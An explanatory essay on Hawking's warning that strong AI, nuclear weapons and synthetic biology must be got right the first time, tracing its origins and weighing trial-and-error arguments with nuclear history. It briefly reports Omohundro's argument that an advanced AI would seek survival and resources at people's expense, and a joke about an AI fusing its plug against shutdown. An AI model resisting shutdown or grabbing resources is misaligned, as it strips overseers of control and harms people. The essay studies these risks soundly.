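# Stephen Hawking's warning that nuclear weapons and strong AI must be got right the first time

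## What Hawking wrote and where the words came from

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British cosmologist known for his work on black holes and his popular book *A Brief History of Time*. In his last years he often spoke about artificial intelligence. His final book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after he died. Its ninth chapter ends with a short argument that people mostly make technology safe by using it and correcting what goes wrong. Hawking thought a few technologies are too powerful for this, because people may get only one attempt.

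### The passage

In the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, Hawking makes the argument in four sentences. He writes that with fire, people "messed up repeatedly, then invented the fire extinguisher". With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the design and construction of living things or their parts) and strong artificial intelligence, he wants people to "plan ahead and aim to get things right the first time", because this "may be the only chance we will get". He describes the future as a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it, and urges readers to make sure that wisdom wins.

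Short versions of the warning leave out some of this. "Aim to" is easy to drop, but without it a request for effort becomes a demand for success. Synthetic biology is often left out too. In a 2017 interview with the American broadcaster PRI, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark made the same comparison but named only nuclear weapons and superhuman AI as the dangerous technologies. Dropping the line about the race is a bigger loss. If foresight is racing technology, better foresight would help, and so, presumably, would slower technology. Hawking does not choose between them in the passage.

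He also does not explain there why there might be no second chance. He answers the obvious objection, that people could switch a bad machine off, with fiction and a joke. He mentions a report to the European Parliament that called for a kill switch in every robot, and remarks that this did not help the crew with HAL, the malfunctioning computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A question about pulling the plug follows the closing passage, and he answers with a story in which people ask a computer whether there is a God. It replies that there is now, and fuses the plug.

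### What he meant by strong AI

Hawking never defines strong AI in the chapter, though he writes that he fears the creation of something that can "match or surpass humans". His meaning is clearer in his answers to questions on Reddit in October 2015, which Tegmark (2015) republished as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. In one answer, he discusses "human-level AI and beyond" and then refers to the night before someone switches on "the first strong AI". So he meant AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in general, not just at a task like chess. Tegmark (2017) uses the phrase in nearly the same way in *Life 3.0*, as another name for artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. He keeps "superintelligence" for general intelligence far beyond the human level.

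Philosophers may know the phrase "strong AI" from John Searle, who used it for the different claim that a program could have a mind. That older sense was still in use in Hawking's day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) excerpts an essay in which the software designer Kai Krause reserved the word "Strong" for conscious understanding.

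Hawking writes, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argues that a superintelligent AI will be very good at reaching its goals, and that people will be in trouble if those goals differ from theirs. This danger does not depend on the AI being conscious. His example is someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and Hawking writes of computers with "goals aligned with ours".

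Elsewhere in the chapter he suggests that AI could develop "a will of its own", which sounds more like the film robots he wanted people to stop imagining. The Reddit answers include a step, missing from the book, that would connect the two ideas. Hawking credited it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that surviving and acquiring resources will help an extremely intelligent AI reach whatever goal it has, so it will probably develop a drive to do both, at the expense of people who need the same resources.

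Hawking argues that computers can in principle match or exceed human intelligence. He sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he says evolution implies no qualitative difference between the worm's brain and a human's. The claim about evolution is weak, because many small changes can add up to a difference in kind. A few paragraphs later he makes a stronger argument, that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than the particles in a brain. This shows that such machines are possible, but not how hard they would be to build.

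*We won't ever be silicon slaves, insists an AI expert*, a reply to Hawking, argues that some human mental abilities will probably always be beyond computers. Hawking acknowledged that his colleague Roger Penrose disagreed with him about brains and computers.

Hawking expected computers to overtake humans at some point in the next hundred years if they kept to Moore's law, the regular doubling of their speed and memory. He can hardly have calculated this from the doubling time, because he made the same forecast with two different ones. He used two years in a May 2015 talk reported by Tech Monitor and eighteen months in the book. Over a century, the shorter time gives about a hundred thousand times as much growth. On Reddit he was more careful, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

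### What he asked for

Hawking wanted research and preparation. He writes that researchers "must work to create AI that can be controlled". He compares humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. He recalls the open letter on AI he signed in January 2015, with Elon Musk and many AI experts, which called for work on preventing the problems while still getting the benefits. He also mentions the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute he opened in Cambridge in October 2016.

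Hawking doesn't ask anyone in the chapter to stop building AI, and he tells readers not to fear change. The only thing he wants stopped is the arms race in autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets. In two talks in 2017, he came a little closer to asking for a pause. *霍金最新演讲*, published by the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 (2017), includes the English text of his video address to a Beijing conference that April, in which he suggested that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and direct research towards AI's benefit to society as well as its capability. He repeated the idea in Lisbon that November, where, as Ingham reported in *Stephen Hawking*, he said people should stop and focus their "thinking". The wording reads more like a call to reflect than a call for a moratorium.

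### Where the fire comparison came from

Much of the chapter predates the book, and some of it began as joint work. Tegmark recounts that he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014, as a nonprofit concerned with technologies that could destroy humanity or help it flourish. At its first meeting, at his house on 15 March, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek proposed a newspaper article on the risks of AI. Tegmark recruited Hawking and Stuart Russell, the co-author of the standard AI textbook. After many edits, and rejections from *The New York Times* and other American papers, he posted the piece on the Huffington Post.

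The article was out by 22 April, when the blogger Eugene Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*. A British version, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), followed in May. In it, the four signatories wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They also wrote that particles could be arranged to out-compute a brain, and they distinguished between who controls AI in the short term and whether anyone can control it in the long term. Hawking's chapter repeats all of this, often word for word. In the text Wei quoted, the aliens send a "text message" and the institutes studying the problem are "small". The book keeps the words "text" and "small", which are missing from the British version. The article does not mention fire.

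Every year the website Edge put one question to a large group of scientists and writers, and for 2015 it was "What do you think about machines that think?" Tegmark (2015) introduced the example of fire in his answer, *Let's Get Prepared!*, writing that people who had learned to make fire went on to develop fire extinguishers and fire safety codes. He continued that with "nuclear energy, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence", it matters more and more to get the effect on society right, and wisdom must match power. MIRI says the essays were submitted in January, and Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) was pointing readers to them by the 21st.

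Hawking followed in May, at Google's Zeitgeist conference near London. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he advised, lists the video of the talk, *Theoretical Physicist* (Hawking, 2015), under 12 May. An online transcript, *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History*, has the sentences about fire and the single chance almost exactly as in the book, except that "technology" is singular and "fire extinguisher" is preceded by "a". CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) reported the line about the race at the time.

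Tegmark then repeated the comparison, this time including the point that there is only one chance. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), he added the example of cars, which people made safer with driving schools, seat belts and airbags, and called for a change from a "reactive" to a "proactive" approach. In *Life 3.0*, he discusses the comparison at more length and argues that as technology grows more powerful, it must reach a point where one accident could outweigh all its benefits. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias.

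| Date | Speaker or writer | Technologies set against fire | The single chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Tegmark, Edge answer | nuclear energy, synthetic biology, AI | absent |
| May 2015 | Hawking, Zeitgeist talk | nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, strong AI | "may be the only chance" |
| January 2016 | Tegmark, essay | nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, future strong AI | "might be the only time" |
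| 2017 | Tegmark, *Life 3.0*, quoted on Overcoming Bias | ever more powerful technology; global nuclear war as an example | one accident could outweigh all benefits |
| September 2017 | Tegmark, interview with PRI | nuclear weapons, superhuman AI | "probably the only chance" |
| October 2018 | Hawking, chapter 9 | nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, strong AI | "may be the only chance" |

Tegmark published the comparison about four months before Hawking used it in his talk. But Tegmark's January answer lacks the idea that gives the warning its force, that there may be no second attempt. Hawking's talk is the earliest of these texts to include that idea, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published it in 2002. These texts don't establish who drafted Hawking's sentence. Tegmark may have supplied it for the talk, Hawking may have sharpened something he had read, or the two may have worked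 it out together.

Tegmark (2015) noted in *Hawking AI speech* that Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's institute. Moss (2014) lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre.

The anthill analogy shows how freely such material moved between Tegmark and Hawking. In Tegmark's Edge answer, people who do not hate ants want to build a hydroelectric dam, and it is "too bad for the ants". By October Hawking had posted a longer version on Reddit, with an "evil ant-hater" and a green-energy project, and the book repeats that version almost word for word. Hawking also had a practical reason to reuse good sentences, whoever wrote them first. Late in life he composed everything by twitching a facial muscle in response to a computer screen.

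### An old sentence in a posthumous book

Hawking spoke the line to a Google audience almost three years before he died, but it can pass for a deathbed warning because *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* appeared after his death. The publisher, John Murray Press, adds to that impression by describing the book as "his final thoughts on the universe's biggest questions". Hawking left the book unfinished. According to the publisher's account, quoted in Matin Durrani's Physics World review, *Stephen Hawking's final book*, the gaps were filled from an "enormous personal archive" of speeches, interviews, essays and articles, and his colleagues, family and estate helped to complete the text. Durrani complained that he could not tell which sentences were new.

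Hawking does not seem to have repeated the comparison often in his last years, either. His speech at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre in October 2016, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, mentions fire only as something that people learned to master. The comparison is also missing from the 知识分子 transcript of the Beijing address, although that address supplied much of the chapter's material, including HAL and the European Parliament's report. Ingham's long extracts from the Lisbon talk, which VOA's *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges Caution* (2017) dates to 6 November 2017, do not include the line, but Hawking may have used it elsewhere in the talk.

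The book leaves out some of the optimism in Hawking's talks. At Zeitgeist, between the single chance and the race, he called himself an optimist and looked forward to billions of years of life flourishing in the cosmos. The book omits that passage. In Beijing he said he was "at heart an optimist" while describing the Leverhulme Centre, but the matching passage in the chapter lacks those words. The chapter does keep a remark that, although he is well known as an optimist about the human race, he is "not so sure" that people can stay in command of the technology. Whether Hawking or his editors made the cuts, they make him seem gloomier in the book than in his talks.

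## The argument against learning by trial and error

Written out in steps, Hawking's argument runs:

1. Trial and error makes a technology safe only if people survive the errors, notice them and can correct them in time.
2. Some technologies can produce errors that fail this test.
3. For those technologies, safety has to come from foresight.

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, gives two conditions for learning by trial and error: the effects of errors must be bearable, and people must find out about them fairly promptly. For example, American farmers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net over a tree and its bees, sprayed the tree as usual and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not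 to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly followed the advice.

Trial and error worked less well for arsenic in the soil. Some farmers warned about it early on, but the sprays raised yields at first and their use continued. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards held more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and young trees struggled to survive. In parts of the Mississippi Valley, old arsenic was still ruining rice crops in the 1980s.

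Still, people were around to regret using arsenic and look for other pesticides. Hawking's argument is about terminal errors, which leave nobody able to correct them. Extinction is the obvious case, but a tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would also count.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom applies the argument to existential risks in general, which he defines as threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom points out that people learned to manage dangerous animals, car accidents and epidemics by living through many of them. With existential disasters, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people need foresight and a willingness to act early and accept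 the economic costs and moral drawbacks. The possible disasters he lists include nuclear war, an engineered virus and a superintelligence with badly chosen goals, which cover all three of Hawking's technologies.

The claim that people cannot learn from existential disasters by trial and error is true almost by definition, since a disaster they could recover from would not be existential. It is harder to say which technologies could cause one. Bostrom counts a risk as existential if, given what people know at the time, there is some chance of such a disaster. He therefore includes the first atomic bomb test, which some feared would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. People do have to make decisions based on what they know at the time, but without some minimum probability, almost any sufficiently strange new technology would qualify.

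Bostrom's argument also allows for learning from lesser mistakes. Nobody can learn from a terminal error, but a technology that could cause one may fail in smaller ways first.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on surviving the first failure. Suppose a technology fails in 10% of uses, and after each failure engineers find the cause and halve the failure rate. On average, the first failure takes 10 uses, the second another 20, and the third another 40. After about 70 uses and three failures, the rate has fallen to 1.25%.

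Now suppose the first failure is terminal. Nobody gets the chance to lower the failure rate, so it stays at 10%, and the chance of getting through 70 uses is 0.9 to the power of 70, or about 0.06%.

"The first time" understates what people would need to achieve. Even this unreliable technology has a 90% chance of working the first time, but people go on using it. For a 99% chance of no failure in 100 uses, the failure rate has to drop from 10% to about 0.01% per use. Ordinary trial and error could reach that rate, but it would take ten failures and, on average, more than 10,000 uses.

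The example's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that every failure is terminal. If only one failure in a thousand were terminal, the engineers could go through all ten failures with about a 1% chance of disaster. Trial and error would then be a fairly good method, even for a technology that could in principle kill everyone. The case against it therefore requires some idea of how many survivable errors are likely to come before a terminal one, as well as evidence that a terminal error is possible.

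Relying on foresight is also difficult when failures must be very rare. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the failure rate is below 0.01%, engineers would need about 30,000 uses without a failure, and they cannot safely collect that experience. American nuclear regulators ran into this problem in 1982, when they proposed a target for how rarely reactor accidents should kill people. Morone and Woodhouse point out that an industry of a hundred reactors would need to operate for hundreds of years to show that it had met the target. Analysts could only list the sequences of faults that might lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities, which leaves out any sequence nobody has thought of.

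### Wildavsky's objection

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought foresight was so limited that relying on it would often make people less safe. He called the demand that a technology be proven safe before anyone tries it "trial without error". Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, Wildavsky (1979) defended risk-taking in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*. He developed the case in a book nine years later.

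In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky favors resilience over anticipation. Resilience means learning from error how to recover in better shape, while anticipation means trying to prevent harm beforehand. In passages quoted in the sociologist James Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky argues that people gain much vital knowledge only by trying and using things, and that they must "sample the unknown in small doses" to stay able to cope with surprises. Planners can guard only against dangers they have imagined, but a small trial can reveal others.

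He also thought that bans harm people who are hard to identify, such as patients who would have lived if a drug had reached the market. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he believed that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. He also argued that richer societies are safer, so a rule that slows growth can cause deaths. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, agreed that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that this held at the margin, noting that people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada.

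Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But according to Short, he prefers anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. His exception therefore depends on how much people know, not on whether they could recover from the disaster. People know little about an unfamiliar technology, so Wildavsky would lean towards resilience in the cases where Hawking most wanted planning.

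But resilience requires survivors. Under Wildavsky's own "rule of sacrifice", a system as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks. When one firm goes bankrupt, for example, other firms can learn from its failure. If one failure would destroy the whole system, no one would be left to learn from it. Short makes the related point that backups work only if they do not fail together with the things they back up. He also thought Wildavsky undervalued basic science. With a good theory of a danger, people can learn about it without living through it.

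So Wildavsky does not show that trial and error works where errors are terminal, but he does weaken the last step of the argument, because foresight may be the only method left and still not be good enough. People would then have a reason to hold the technology back or look for a safer way to try it.

### Hanson's doubts about a trend

In a review on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson disputes Tegmark's idea that, as a general trend, people should rely less on trial and error as technology grows more powerful. Hanson writes that technology has mostly advanced gradually, and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent more of them. He calls nuclear power a particularly bad example for Tegmark, because excessive precaution has arguably killed it. Even if there were such a trend, he argues, Tegmark's future AI would be a "huge outlier", able to kill everyone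 the first time anything goes wrong. Hanson thinks such a claim needs a detailed case, which he did not find in Tegmark's book.

The evidence on nuclear power is mixed. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, support Hanson, arguing that safety systems can interfere with one another and that adding more often fails to make a plant safer. *Book Review*, which discusses the history *Safe Enough?*, puts more of the blame on an industry that "tried to move fast and break things".

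These accounts may be compatible. Designers of early reactors relied on a containment building strong enough to hold the worst accident they thought credible. Morone and Woodhouse explain that in the mid-1960s reactors grew so large that nobody could guarantee this, and regulators had to concentrate on preventing accidents from becoming severe. After that there was always another fault to guard against, at further expense. If this is right, the industry's haste to build bigger reactors helped cause the heavy precautions that Hanson complains about.

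A society can recover from a reactor accident. At Three Mile Island, people living within fifty miles received on average less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. If Hanson is right about nuclear power, it shows how much people can lose by treating a recoverable danger as unrecoverable. That is a good reason to be strict in deciding which technologies must be got right the first time, but it doesn't show that there are none.

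The argument also doesn't require technology in general to be heading toward terminal errors. One technology capable of such an error would be enough, and Hawking named three without claiming a general trend. But Hanson is right that those making the argument have the burden of proof. Besides showing that a technology is powerful, they have to explain how an error with it could become impossible to correct, and why smaller failures would not have taught people enough by then.

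### Two economic models

Economists have modelled a milder version of the problem, in which a new technology may turn out to be harmful and people may be unable to give it up. Two of these models lead to different advice, mainly because their assumptions about how people learn differ.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. In that disaster, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back to the old one. The damage grows with the new technology's capability.

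Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one lies ahead. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it does, then *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*) while no disaster occurs. With the paper's illustrative values of 20% for the starting probability and 5% for *λ*, *μ* falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and 3% after forty. A sector should switch once its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is *μ* times *λ*, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times everything it would lose from then on.

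It is therefore best to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. In the paper's example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, damages run from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. In the model, the first sectors switch sooner with the faster-growing technology, after roughly 9 years instead of 18. The last sectors should wait longer, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a few years' delay is a small loss compared with such large long-run gains. Private firms will move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

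All this assumes that people learn equally fast no matter how little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. They say early use might help people learn, but leave that for later work.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans uses a two-period model in which people learn about AI's harms by adopting it. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. That chance is zero if nobody adopts AI and rises to 100% if everybody does.

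Some illustrative numbers help here too. Say that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that any harm would cost 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If use reveals the harm and people can reverse course, the planner should adopt it fully at any chance up to about 39%. A bad result costs one period, and a good one clears the way for the next. (This figure follows from Gans's payoff formula, as his January 2024 draft misprints the threshold.)

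If people cannot reverse course, caution returns, though not completely. At a 20% chance of harm, the planner should adopt AI in about 69% of the economy at first, where a planner unable to learn would have adopted it everywhere. At 26%, the planner should still adopt it in about 47%, just to find out. Gans compares first-period adoption under each assumption with what a planner would choose if no learning were possible:

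| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | faster | slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
| From time or laboratory work | no change | slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Neither model includes a terminal error. Acemoglu and Lensman subtract damages from output, and they acknowledge that this may not suit existential risks. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and his planner always survives to the second period. If the harm were terminal, people would discover it only when the disaster happened, and nobody could use the knowledge. Gans's argument for moving quickly would then hold only if using the technology also produced survivable warning signs. The case for delay also has a weakness, because waiting does little good unless somebody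 is learning in the meantime.

### Trials where errors stay small

People can test a dangerous technology where errors will stay small, rather than forbid every trial. When the consequences of error could be severe, Morone and Woodhouse recommend that regulators first limit the damage an error can do, and then proceed by trial and error.

Writers who disagree about how fast to proceed with AI make similar proposals for trying it where it would do less harm. Gans argued in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors where the technology could do little harm adopt it freely and the rest wait. Wildavsky's idea of taking risks in small doses is similar.

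A small trial is useful only if its results also apply at full scale. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they deliberately let water boil in small experimental reactors. The reactors stayed controllable, and the industry went on to build boiling-water reactors. A realistic test of a full meltdown would have meant melting a large reactor somewhere remote, and Morone and Woodhouse doubted that even several such tests would resolve much of the uncertainty, because a meltdown can unfold in so many ways. Gans sees a similar limit for AI. Laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but miss how people will change their behaviour once everyone is using it. When a trial small enough to be safe is too small to reveal the danger, people have to work out in advance what the trial cannot show.

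## How nuclear weapons and synthetic biology were handled

Hawking opposed nuclear weapons long before he compared them with AI. He had been a patron of the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility since it formed in 1992, and of its predecessor, Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, according to the group's *In memory of Prof Stephen Hawking* (2018). In January 2007 he helped announce in London that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was moving its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, from seven to five minutes to midnight. He said scientists had a duty to alert the public to the danger if governments did not "render nuclear weapons obsolete" (Connor, *Hawking warns*, 2007).

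Hawking said of the past that "but for good luck, we would all be dead" (Brumfiel, 2007, *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*). In July 2016 he signed a letter against renewing Britain's nuclear-armed submarines (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2016, *Stephen Hawking and other leading scientists urge MPs to vote against Trident*). He blamed human aggression for much of the danger. At the Science Museum in February 2015, he said that a major nuclear war would end civilisation and "maybe" the human race, the International Business Times reported. Two years later he told *The Times* that aggression might destroy everyone "by nuclear or biological war" (quoted in Abramson, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'*).

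These remarks complicate his comparison, because if luck has kept people alive, they have survived so far without getting nuclear weapons right. The comparison also depends on what "right" means, since a test that goes as planned, an arsenal that never explodes by accident and a world that avoids nuclear war are separate achievements.

### Two calculations

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division. Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the reasoning in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. That was thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test,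 so the report may differ from what the physicists had worked out before the test.

The calculation compares the energy gained from fusion with the energy lost to radiation. In extremely hot air, nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which could heat the surrounding air and keep the reaction going. But hot electrons give off radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

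Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched and that all the energy released would stay in the hot region. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at just over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball that large, escaping radiation would take even more energy from the electrons.

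The report nevertheless ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

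Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, took the possibility seriously. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. LA-602 shows that the reaction dies out if the physicists' assumptions and arithmetic are right, but it does not estimate the probability that they were wrong.

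That omission can matter more than the calculation itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The full probability of a disaster is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the safety argument. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand is flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when it is, then the overall chance is about one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake.

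Weapons designers seriously underestimated the force of a hydrogen bomb that the United States set off on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, when planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the designers had also underestimated their uncertainty.

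The bomb used a new fuel, in which about 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of lawsuits over particle colliders, the designers had left lithium-7 out of their model. In the usual explanation, repeated in The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It*, neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. *The Black Hole Case* describes a different reaction, in which lithium-7 became lithium-6 and gave off extra neutrons. The National Security Archive wrote in 2014 that the exact cause of the miscalculation was still classified.

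LA-602 allowed for what was unknown by assuming that nitrogen was more reactive than there was reason to believe. The designers of Bravo did the opposite when they in effect assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, which made the bomb look weaker than it was.

Fallout from the Bravo test reached inhabited islands within hours. In *Castle Bravo*, an official history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. Fallout also hit the 23 crew members of the *Fukuryu Maru*, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the declared danger area. The National Security Archive notes that the US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreigners from gathering information, not to protect anyone's health. After the test, the United States made the area ten times larger. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt to testing that April, but public anger over Bravo helped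 lead to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

People learned from Bravo, but slowly, and only after it had harmed islanders and fishermen who had never agreed to the experiment. If the missing reaction had been in the ignition calculation instead, nobody would have been left to correct the error. Ord draws this contrast in *The Precipice* (2020). Two calculations are too few to give an error rate, but they show that excellent physicists working on the same kind of problem could get one badly wrong.

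### Accidents and false alarms

Nuclear arsenals became safer largely through trial and error. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming steps, much as it would have if the crew had dropped it on a target. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

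The United States added many of its safeguards to weapons it had already deployed. From 1962 it fitted coded locks to bombs kept in Europe, so that nobody could use them without authorisation. In 1968, after a bomber crash in Greenland scattered plutonium across the ice, it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. In 1977, sixteen years after the Goldsboro accident, it introduced a bomb with "strong links" and "weak links". The strong links block the firing circuit until they receive a particular signal, and the weak links are built to fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to explode. Older designs remained in service long afterwards.

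A detonation at Goldsboro would have been a terrible but recoverable error, provided that nobody in Washington mistook it for a Soviet attack. False alarms create the danger of such a mistake more directly. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

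It is unclear how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which showed nothing. Soviet engineers were able to learn from the fault and correct it only because Petrov, or somebody above him, would not act on a faulty warning.

### What survival shows

Some scientists tried to plan ahead. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make an arms race hard to prevent, and urged international control. The United States proposed a form of this the next year, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The committee had foreseen the arms race but had no way to make governments act on its warning.

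The world also had time to learn, because the first bombs were few. Their use on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over a hundred thousand people and showed everyone else what such weapons do to cities. Arsenals grew to around 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. "The first time" therefore describes the nuclear danger poorly, because humanity survived the first use of the bomb in war but might not have recovered from a full exchange forty years later.

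The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those 77 years, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 46%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record alone rules out only risks above roughly 3.8% a year. Even a 1% yearly risk, if it continued, would make a nuclear war more likely than not within the next century.

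A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it, so anyone looking back will find that no such war happened, whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence about the risk. The problem matters less for nuclear war than for atmospheric ignition, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors.

Near misses do not settle the question either. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that complicated safety systems failed in ways their operators had not expected. But none of those incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, and someone more confident could credit that to backups, procedures and sensible officers. At Goldsboro, some safeguards failed but a switch worked, so the accident can be cited as evidence of either luck or good design.

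Defenders of deterrence argue that nuclear weapons made the world safer. Kenneth Waltz, Sagan's opponent in a long debate, held that leaders act cautiously when escalation, even if unlikely, could destroy their cities. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before Hiroshima and have fought none since. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, fear of nuclear war gave both sides a strong reason to compromise. On this view, fear partly explains what Hawking called luck.

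Even if Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make states more cautious, they may not make the world safer overall. Deterrence can make war much rarer but also much worse, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often deterrence fails. If it fails once in ten thousand years, it may well have saved lives, but failing once a century would be a disaster. Seventy-seven years of experience is too little to show which rate is closer to the truth.

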